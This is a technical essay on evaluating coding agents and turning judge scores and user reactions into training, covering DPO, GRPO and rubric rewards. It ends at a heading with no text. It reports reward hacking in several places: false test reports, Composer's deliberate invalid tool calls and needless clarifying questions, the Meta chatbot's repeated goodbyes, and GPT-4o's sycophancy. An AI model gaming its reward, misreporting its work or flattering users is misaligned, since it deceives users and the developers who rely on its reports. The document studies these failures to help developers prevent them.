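The error can be larger. With the same judge, a true rate of 10% would be measured as 27%, and a true rate of 95% would be measured as 86.5%. The judge also understates changes, so a real improvement of 10 points appears as only 7.

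*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates. Suppose the developer estimated those rates from 100 good and 100 bad responses, and the suite has 500 cases. The 95% interval is then roughly 48% to 66%. Treating the judge as perfect would give 56% to 64%, which is much too narrow. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then collecting more of whichever kind of response contributes more to the uncertainty.

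The correction works badly for rare events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. The classifier wrongly matched about 3.2% of dissimilar pairs, so an observed rate below 3.2% would give a negative estimate, which the researchers set to zero. The correction also can't help if a check reports no failures. The release check that Zhang and colleagues studied passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch.

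The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates stay fixed. The share of good responses may change from one version to the next, but the judge must still pass 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Suppose a new version of the coding agent writes more convincing false reports, and the judge now passes 40% of its bad responses. If the true pass rate has fallen to 50%, the judge will pass 65% of all responses, and the old formula will correct this to 64%. The developer would see an improvement from 57% to 64% even though the agent had got worse.

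Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. The paper measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On mathematics questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 on answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, it scored 0.18 and 0.53 respectively. In one of these subjects, a comparison that used the same judge error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

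The developer can guard against this by having people grade a fresh sample from every version under comparison. This is especially important if the new version was trained on the judge's grades, because that training can teach it to produce the kinds of bad responses that the judge passes.

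## Turning scores into changes in the model

A developer who trusts the judge's grades can use them to rewrite the agent's instructions or to train its weights. The main routes need different data and suit different failures:

| Route | What the developer needs | Main cost | Failures it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the prompt, skills or rules | A few failures with explanations | An expert's time, or a few dollars of model calls | The agent lacks an instruction or a local fact |
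| Fine-tuning on good answers | Corrected answers, or the best of several attempts | Writing or selecting the answers | The right answer is easy to demonstrate, even if the model never produces it |
| Preference pairs | A better and a worse answer to the same case | Building well-matched pairs | People can compare two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one |
| Reinforcement learning | Cases that can be rerun many times, and an automatic grader | Many attempts per case, each of which needs grading | The model sometimes gets it right, but not reliably |

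According to hamel.dev's *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model*, Will Brown and Florian Brand advise leaving training until last, even though their employer, Prime Intellect, offers reinforcement learning as a service. They would first read the traces, then fix the test and its environment, then improve the context and the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, multiplying the time limits by five raised a score from 46.3% to 60.97%, so a developer who had trained the model to close that gap would have been compensating for a fault in the test.

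Some failures are also beyond the reach of training. Mu and Shen (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, split an agent's performance into the best result its harness allows and what the model loses through its own poor decisions:

$$\text{performance} = \text{ceiling of the harness} - \text{mismatch of the model}.$$

Training can only reduce the mismatch. If the harness gives the coding agent no way to start the database that the tests need, the agent can learn to admit that it hasn't run the tests, but training can't enable it to run them.

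### Editing skills and rules

Rao and Callison-Burch tested how much a small model improves when given better instructions. They had Llama 3.1 8B review ten scientific papers and graded the reviews against ten yes-or-no criteria. Without instructions the reviews averaged 0.17, and with a vague one-line skill (a set of written instructions for one kind of task) they averaged 0.47. Another model then read the failed criteria, with the judge's explanations, and rewrote the skill. One revision raised the average to 0.85, compared with 0.82 for a skill curated by experts.

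The 95% intervals for those last two scores overlap (0.81 to 0.89 and 0.79 to 0.85), so the revised skill may be no better than the experts' skill. When a different judge graded a fresh set of reviews, the revised skill scored 0.74, the experts' skill 0.78 and the vague skill 0.58, and the intervals for the first two again overlapped. The revision therefore seems to have helped, but the gain was 0.38 in the first comparison and 0.16 in the second. Both comparisons used the ten papers that the feedback came from, and the revising model had been given the criteria that the reviews failed, so the gain may not carry over to other papers or another rubric.

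After the revision, only half of the reviews met the criterion for conciseness, whereas all of the earlier ones had. Although the new skill included an instruction to check statements against the paper, 40% to 60% of the reviews still contained invented details. Instructing the coding agent to report only results it has seen might likewise reduce its false test reports without eliminating them.

A developer can also write the rules as ordinary code. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a large Chinese logistics carrier that recommends whether to approve or reject appeals about damaged parcels. Over 22 days and 3,349 cases, a human curator studied the errors and revised the rules, which ran as a Python program that never called a model. The paper reports 79.6% accuracy for the program, compared with 72.7% for the language model it replaced.

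That comparison uses the cases on which the curator developed the rules, and most appeals succeed anyway. A program that approved everything would have beaten the old model too:

| Cases | Approving everything | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| 993 used to develop the rules | 74.6% | 79.6% |
| 1,462 held out | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| 894 from a recent week, partly used for the rules | 74.6% | 76.8% |

On the held-out cases, the edits made during the 22 days raised accuracy only from 77.0% to 77.3%. The final rules are more useful than the accuracy suggests, because they catch 29% of the appeals that should be rejected, while approving everything would catch none. But the answers counted as correct are the decisions of human auditors who could see the system's recommendation first. If some auditors went along with it, the measured accuracy is too high.

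The rules were most useful for things a model could hardly have known. For example, the carrier's software displays a parcel's current liability code, which an auditor may have changed minutes earlier. An early rule treated it as the original code, and accuracy fell to 70% on one small batch, from 90% on the previous one, until the curator corrected the rule. In a separate test on 139 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 made the right decision in 82.7% of cases without rules and 74.1% with a first draft of them. Automatic refinement of the rules took eight rounds and cost $5 to $10, whereas the same kind of refinement by hand had taken about 70 hours of expert time. With the automatically refined rules, the model made the right decision in 80.6% of cases, still no better than without rules, but it chose the right one of the carrier's own categories in 50.4% of cases, up from 36.7%.

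A developer should compare any new rule with having no rule, using cases other than those that prompted it. Some edits generalise. *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) reports that skills drawn from agents' past sessions in one harness added 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points when moved to another. By contrast, *TransHarness* (2026) reports that an automatic method for rewriting harnesses improved results on the tasks it was tuned on but worsened results on a different benchmark.

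### Fine-tuning on answers and pairs

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Given a prefix $x$ and a good answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token after the ones before it. For the false test report, $x$ could be the trace up to the final message, and $y$ an honest version of that message. A person or a stronger model can write it. Alternatively, the developer can sample several reports from the agent itself and keep those that the judge scores highest, though this works only if some of them are good.

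The example has to be a good answer given what the agent has seen. Suppose an expert runs the tests on her own computer, finds that they pass, and corrects the report to "I ran the tests and all 14 pass". The tests do pass, but the prefix contains no test run, so fine-tuning on this answer would teach the agent to make the kind of unsupported claim that the developer wants to remove.

The same applies to actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment on planning chemical syntheses, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on sessions recorded in a harness with extra tools. The model then had to work in a harness without those tools, where it kept trying to call them until it ran out of turns. It solved 12% of the problems, the same share as before the training.

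Preference pairs add the information that a particular answer is worse. A recorded failure supplies the worse half of the pair for free, and the developer needs only a better answer to the same prefix. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, lowers

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

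Here $y^+$ is the better answer, $y^-$ the worse one, $\pi_0$ the model before training, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how strongly the model is kept close to $\pi_0$. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. This can happen even if both become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls by a larger factor, so the agent might stop claiming that tests passed without becoming more likely to write the honest report in the pair. The two answers should be alike in other respects, because if the honest reports are always longer, the agent may just learn to write more.

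The rubric survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classifies both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation as offline training. The developer can collect all the answers before training starts, which makes both methods simpler to run than reinforcement learning. But after some training, the agent may no longer make the mistakes in the old traces, and may make new ones that no training pair covers.

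### Reinforcement learning on one test case

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using on-policy data, which are answers from the current version of the model being trained. The model attempts a case, a grader gives the attempt a numerical reward, such as the weighted rubric score, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular method of this kind. The model writes a group of answers to the same case, and the algorithm compares each score $r_i$ with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$. The result is the answer's advantage:

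$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Suppose the coding agent has edited the date function without running the tests, and writes four different final reports. The five-criterion rubric for the date bug gives them these scores:

| Final report | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the edit and says that all tests pass | 0.2 | about −1.4 |
| Describes the edit and doesn't mention tests | 0.6 | 0 |
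| Gives only the command for running the tests | 0.6 | 0 |
| Describes the edit, admits that the tests haven't run, and gives the command | 1.0 | about +1.4 |

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so the advantage of the honest report is $0.4/0.28$, or about 1.4. For a group of $n$ answers, the update to the weights is roughly in the direction

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

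which raises the probability of the honest report, lowers that of the false one, and gives no push to the other two. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model.

If all four reports had scored 0.2, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the case, however bad the reports were. The same is true if all four are perfect. This is why Brown and Brand recommend training only when the model scores above 0 and below 100% on the test. When the grade is simply pass or fail and the model passes with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both results is

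$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

With groups of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 97% for a case that the model passes a fifth of the time, but only 15% for one that it passes once in a hundred attempts. For the harder case, the developer could first fine-tune the model on a few corrected answers, until it passes often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

A weighted rubric makes more cases usable, because attempts that all fail can still earn different scores. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, presents this partial credit as the main advantage over a pass-or-fail reward. However, GRPO rewards the best attempt in a group even if that attempt is bad. Suppose three attempts skip the tests and claim success, scoring 0.2 each, while a fourth runs the tests, sees two failures and still claims success. The fourth scores 0.6 under the example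 rubric, so its advantage is about +1.7 and training would encourage it.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes trouble too. Scores of 0.59, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.61 produce the same advantages as the scores in the table, even though their differences may be only noise from the judge. Some versions of GRPO therefore subtract the mean without dividing.

Long sessions also make it hard to target feedback at the specific mistake. Basic GRPO applies one advantage to everything the agent wrote, so penalizing a false sentence at the end of a 40-step session also makes the correct edit before it less likely. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor used more specific feedback to train Composer 2.5. When the model made a wrong tool call, the team inserted text suggesting better ones and used the corrected output to teach the model.

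### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rubric scores as a reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*, using about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. Stronger models wrote a rubric for each prompt, based on a reference answer. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Gunjal and colleagues tried adding up the criteria with fixed weights, but got the best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10.

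Compared with training on a 1-to-10 score from a judge that had no rubric, this produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench result is less independent of the training setup than the GPQA-Diamond result. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, while GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers.

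The baseline also lacked the reference answers. When the judge could compare each answer with a reference, the rubric's advantage was small. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 medical prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, makes it possible to separate the two effects (the figures are HealthBench scores):

| Reward | No reference answer | Reference answer used |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
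| Judge's overall score, guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric added about 8 points when neither method used a reference and about 4 when both did. Human-written rubrics gave 34.8%, about the same as the best automatic ones. Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers gave only 20.4%, so for this model and this test, training the model on grades of its own attempts worked much better than training it on expert answers.

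Removing the negative criteria from the rubrics did not change the score (37.2% either way). Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric in advance has difficulty predicting which mistakes will matter. A developer who starts from traces of recorded failures doesn't have to predict them, so negative criteria might be more useful there. The experiment didn't test this, and it didn't include agents that use tools.

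Rubrics may help even where a program can check the final answer. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* reports average improvements of 5.4% to 8.4% in four areas, including mathematics and chemistry, over reinforcement learning that rewarded only verifiable answers. Its method also uses rubrics to guide the model's attempts, so not all of the gain comes from the reward.

Grading can be cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 321 prompts for 50 steps, with eight answers per prompt, and paid about $12 for the judge. The average rubric score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 after 25 steps, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. They picked step 25 because it had the highest score on those same 81 prompts, which biases the result upward. With a second judge and fresh answers, the gain shrank to 0.023, small enough to be due to chance. Without checks during training,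 a developer would have ended up with a worse model than the original. A rising score can also be misleading, because models learn to exploit weak judges and gaps in the rubric. For a coding agent, the attempts would cost far more than the grading, because each one is a whole session in a working project.

### Training in a different harness

Developers often train agents in a simplified harness with a short prompt, a few tools and a basic loop. *Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can teach the wrong behaviour, because a production harness changes what the model sees. It may replace old messages with a summary, insert saved memories and skills, rewrite tool descriptions, and retry failed calls.

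Suppose the coding agent trains in short sessions where the full test output is always visible. It may learn to report that output accurately. In a long session with a real user, however, the harness might replace the output with the summary "ran the tests after the first edit". The agent then has to recognise that it no longer knows the result, or that the result is out of date, which it never had to do in training.

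Training on logs from the production harness brings different problems. The logs mix the agent's own messages with background model calls, such as those that write the summaries, and text rebuilt from a log may not split into the same tokens the model originally read. Li and colleagues therefore connect the production agent to the training software, which generates every reply and records the exact tokens. However, their training mode switches off summaries, memory and retries to keep background calls out of the data, so the agent in the example would still get no practice with a summarised test result.

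Their experiment doesn't measure the harm from a simplified harness either, because both versions of each model trained in the production harness and differed only in the update rule. At each of the two model sizes, the version trained with the new rule solved three more tasks out of 100, which is within the margin of error.

Other studies measured the effect of changing the harness. *CoTrace* (2026) ran the same fine-tuned model on a set of software bugs in two harnesses. The model fixed 35.0% of the bugs in the harness developed alongside it, but only 24.7% in a minimal third-party harness. It ended 155 attempts without submitting any code in the minimal harness, compared with 64 in the other. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) adapted the harness while training the model. Removing the adapted tools and automatic checks at deployment lowered performance by up to 7.7 percentage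 points. But the gains from the written skills persisted after the researchers removed them, so the model had apparently learned their content.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that relied on the training harness to prompt them to reflect or stop, and then failed to plan on their own in other harnesses. It recommends training in several harnesses that differ in useful ways. The evidence for simply mixing harnesses is weak so far. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) used four harnesses, and reinforcement learning improved on fine-tuning by at most 0.77 percentage points on average, which could be due to chance. Scores differed by 7.13 points between the best and worst harness. *Harness-S* (2026) had more success training the model to do in its basic harness what it could previously do only in modified versions. The gains carried over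 to Claude Code and OpenClaw, although scores there stayed below those in the training harness.

This dependence also complicates the choice of a new harness. Mu and Shen found that some new harnesses performed worse than the old one when swapped in without retraining, because the model had adapted to the old one. After further training, the model outperformed the original agent with every one of these harnesses that had a higher ceiling. A developer who compares harnesses without retraining may therefore reject the better one.

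A company that controls both the model and the product can avoid much of the mismatch. According to the *Composer 2 technical report*, Cursor trained that model with reinforcement learning in realistic sessions, using the same tools and harness as the deployed product. But Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then behaves differently in training than in production.

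## Learning directly from users' reactions

Writing test cases, rubrics and corrected answers takes work, and a developer can skip all three by training on how users react to the model's output. A user may complain, accept a suggestion, delete the agent's code or say thank you. These reactions take almost no effort to collect, and they come from real projects. Developers also use them to find failures worth testing, where a misread reaction only wastes a reviewer's time, whereas in training it changes the model.

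### Comparing an answer with and without the follow-up

A user's next message often explains what was wrong with the model's answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) turns that message into training signal without a judge or a corrected answer. The method relies on the fact that a model can often answer better after reading the complaint.

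Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the model's answer and $o$ the user's follow-up. The method runs the model over the same answer twice, once with $x$ alone and once with $o$ added to the prompt as a message from the future. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the $i$-th token of $y$, given the tokens before it, in the first run, and $q_i$ its probability in the second. The token's advantage is the log-ratio

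$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

If the follow-up makes a token less likely, $A_i$ is negative and training lowers that token's probability. If the follow-up makes it more likely, training raises it. On average, this has the same effect as training the model to imitate what it would have written if it had seen the follow-up, so the researchers call it self-distillation.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. When the model's context includes the objection, it assigns a lower probability to the extra words, so training discourages those words but not the "YES".

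The same could happen to the coding agent if the programmer replied that it had never run the tests. Suppose the agent gave the word "pass" a probability of 0.6 when it wrote the report, and 0.1 when the complaint was added to its context. Then $A_i = \log(0.1/0.6)$, or about −1.8. The complaint would hardly change the probabilities of the words describing the edit, so training would have little effect on them, whereas basic GRPO would penalise the whole report.

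Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat that favours conversations with signs of feedback. They trained four models on the same data (each cell shows the score before and after training):

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
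| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B gained most on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, but lost about 13% of its score on the hard prompts, which are mathematics and coding problems. A developer of a coding agent might reasonably reject this update for that reason. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, the gains were only 0.2 to 1.3 points. None of the tests involved an agent using tools.

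The selection of conversations mattered too. WildFeedback keeps about 3% of WildChat. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of the same size, its AlpacaEval score rose to 50.7 instead of 51.9, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The loss was small for such messy data, partly because a follow-up on a new topic hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns little from it.

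The method can also adapt a model to one person quickly. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. This is a reason for caution when many people share a model, because one user's taste could become the default for everyone.

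Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* by splitting each message into parts. Suppose the programmer writes that the agent never ran the tests, asks for shorter variable names, and then requests a changelog. Any good answer to the original request would have reported the tests honestly, so that part trains the model's default behaviour. The request for shorter names is an optional refinement, so it trains a second component that decides case by case whether to adjust the default answer. The changelog is a new request, so neither component learns from it. The system performed well on two benchmarks of learning from feedback, but the model being improved also sorts the feedback. If it mistakes a preference for a requirement, that preference would still affect the answers every user gets.

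For agents, the result of an action can take the place of the user's message. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* uses such results for self-distillation, and *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) measured which information helps. Performance was 4.5 points lower when the version of the model with hindsight saw only the next observation than when it also saw the final outcome and a written diagnosis of the turn. With the diagnosis alone, performance was only 1.0 point lower than with all three. The false test report comes at the end of a session, with no later tool result to contradict it, so it would need a diagnosis from somebody who had checked the trace.

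### Mixed results from the same kind of logs

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also trained on WildChat and a second collection, LMSYS, but had much less success. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone. They then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the rewrites.

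Showing the complaint to the rewriter improved results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. Vicuna trained on WildChat, for example, scored 6.86 with the complaint and 6.38 without it. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, the complaint made results worse in all four combinations. Mistral trained on WildChat scored 31.8 with it and 51.7 without it. Rewriting randomly chosen answers also worked at least as well on WildBench as rewriting the answers that drew complaints.

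One likely reason is that a complaint often adds to the request. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of rewrite using a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. On the LMSYS conversations, the rewrite based on the complaint won only 19% of comparisons when the reward model was given the original request alone, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. A model trained on such rewrites may learn to guess at wishes the user never expressed, which is harmful when the instructions are already clear. The data were also noisy. On fully labelled conversations, the prompt used to detect feedback found only 36% of the messages that contained it.

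These results contradict the gains from self-distillation less directly than they seem to. Kleine Buening and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of individual tokens using the model's own interpretation of the user's follow-up, while Liu and colleagues trained on whole answers from another model. The two groups also started from different models, so no comparison between their results isolates the effect of the method.

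Praise was a particularly poor guide. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Praise is also scarce. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 12% of the conversations used to build WildFeedback contain dissatisfaction and only 5% contain satisfaction.

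DRIFT therefore uses the complaints. It takes the answer that displeased the user as the worse half of a preference pair, then shows the current model the complaint and has it write the better half. It trains on these pairs with DPO and repeats the process with fresh answers. Over two rounds, the best WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 58.4 for a 14-billion-parameter model. A rival method that used praised answers as the better half lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9. In a longer run, DRIFT peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth.

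It is less clear how much the users' complaints contributed to this gain. The method never checks that the new answer is better than the old one, which came from an older ChatGPT model and may have been worse in many ways. When Wang and colleagues hid the complaint while the model wrote its new answers, the results were only slightly worse. They also ran DRIFT on a dataset where GPT-4 had scored the answers and no user had reacted to them. The larger model improved to 59.3, more than it had with real complaints. Most of the benefit may therefore come from repeatedly pairing new answers with weak ones.

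### Training on what people accept and keep

Programming tools record behaviour that is easier to interpret than a message. Cursor's Tab model suggests code as the programmer types, and the programmer either accepts the suggestion or doesn't. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

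$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model earns more by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%.

Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer code suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, and were interrupted less often.

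Cursor later applied the same idea to Composer, its coding agent. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from sessions with the current version. Software in the editor and on Cursor's servers converts users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. The company then checks the new version for regressions on its evaluation suites and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data close to on-policy. Jackson and colleagues write that the reward is noisy even with such recent data, so each update needs a large batch, and that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

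In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, agent edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures itself, without giving the number of users or the margin of error. The faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. An edit can also stay in the codebase because nobody checked it carefully, as with the date function.

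Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. One was to make an invalid tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid calls, so this let Composer avoid a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure −1, for example, a task with a 30% chance of success is worth −0.4 on average, while an invalid call is worth 0. Cursor had not intended this zero, unlike the one in Tab's reward, which is there to teach restraint. It fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

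In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask for clarification when an edit looked risky, because part of the reward depended on its edits and code it didn't write couldn't count against it. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise needless questions, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

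Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in simulations, because people who need working code will complain. That depends on the trick being visible, as the broken calls and missing edits in Cursor's logs were. A programmer who believes a false test report won't complain about it. Longer tasks may help somewhat. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work for hours at a time, because users will be reacting to a finished result.

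Another option is to train on the code that the user ends up with, without asking them for a correction. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes such a system for code completion at Tencent. When the assistant suggests code, the system marks the text before and after the gap where the suggestion would go, then waits until the programmer has moved on. Another model trims whatever code then fills the gap to the part the programmer needed at the time of the suggestion, and the result becomes the target answer.

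Over five months, the acceptance rate inside Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the assistant rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so part of the improvement may come from better timing and shorter suggestions, which the team had deliberately tuned. Tencent also kept changing its data pipeline during those months, so more user data alone doesn't explain the rise. Among outside customers, the acceptance rate was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for the version without this training. Dong and colleagues warn that the final code is sometimes a quick workaround, which the model would learn as the correct answer.

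### What approval can teach

Users' approval is informative about things they can see and judge, such as whether an answer follows the requested format or a suggestion fits the code. When they can't see what matters, training on approval can reward the wrong behaviour.

Users' reactions can reward a false report more than an honest one. Suppose thanks count as 1, a complaint as −1 and no reaction as 0. An agent that admits it hasn't run the tests gets no reaction. One that falsely reports passing tests gets a complaint if the programmer finds out before replying, which happens with probability $d$, and thanks otherwise. The false report then scores $(1-d) - d = 1 - 2d$ on average, which is more than the honest report's 0 whenever $d$ is below one half. If programmers find out one time in ten, the average is 0.8. Collecting more reactions would estimate this average more precisely but wouldn't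 lower it.

Kongsilp found a similar result in simulated customer service, where customers could read the conversation but not the company's database. A separate model read their reactions and chose which attempts the agent should learn from. It read the reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it chose were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In online shopping tasks, where customers could see the result, an earlier version of the reaction reader mistook polite thanks for a sign of success when customers were giving up, and three of its five training runs collapsed.

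Meta has tested an approval-based reward on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's responses would receive a heart; about 0.1% did. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't optimised for hearts, the predictions correlated very strongly (0.95) with how often users gave hearts in A/B tests.

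The researchers then used the predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and compared the results in a live test:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% interval for the smaller increase is about 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because it treats prompts as independent even though Meta assigned whole users to each version.

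The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The most heavily trained version also sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even to users who weren't leaving. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The predictor also scored some appropriate refusals too low, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to offset the low scores.

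Later work at Meta was more negative. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) concludes that models that predict user signals are unsuitable as a direct reward, after an attempt to use them this way failed in one version of Meta's chatbots. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Cursor had the opposite problem, with a reward that encouraged needless questions. The predictor's scores were also influenced by the type of conversation and the user's earlier mood, neither of which depends on the quality of the latest response. Meta now uses the predictions only as an additional score for choosing among candidate answers.

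### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

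OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

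The checks before the release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's automated evaluations and small A/B test both looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and the A/B test relied on ratings and usage, so it favoured the same agreeableness as the training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results are good.

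In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may give a high rating to an answer that calls their plan brilliant and regret following the plan a month later, but by then the rating has already entered the training data.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that preference training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-rewarded answers. Suppose a model agrees with a false premise in 20% of its answers, but in 40% of its highest-rewarded ones. Training that favours high rewards will then push the rate above 20%, even if most users usually prefer the truth. A developer can check for this before training by scoring a sample of the current model's answers.

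### Manipulation learned from simulated users

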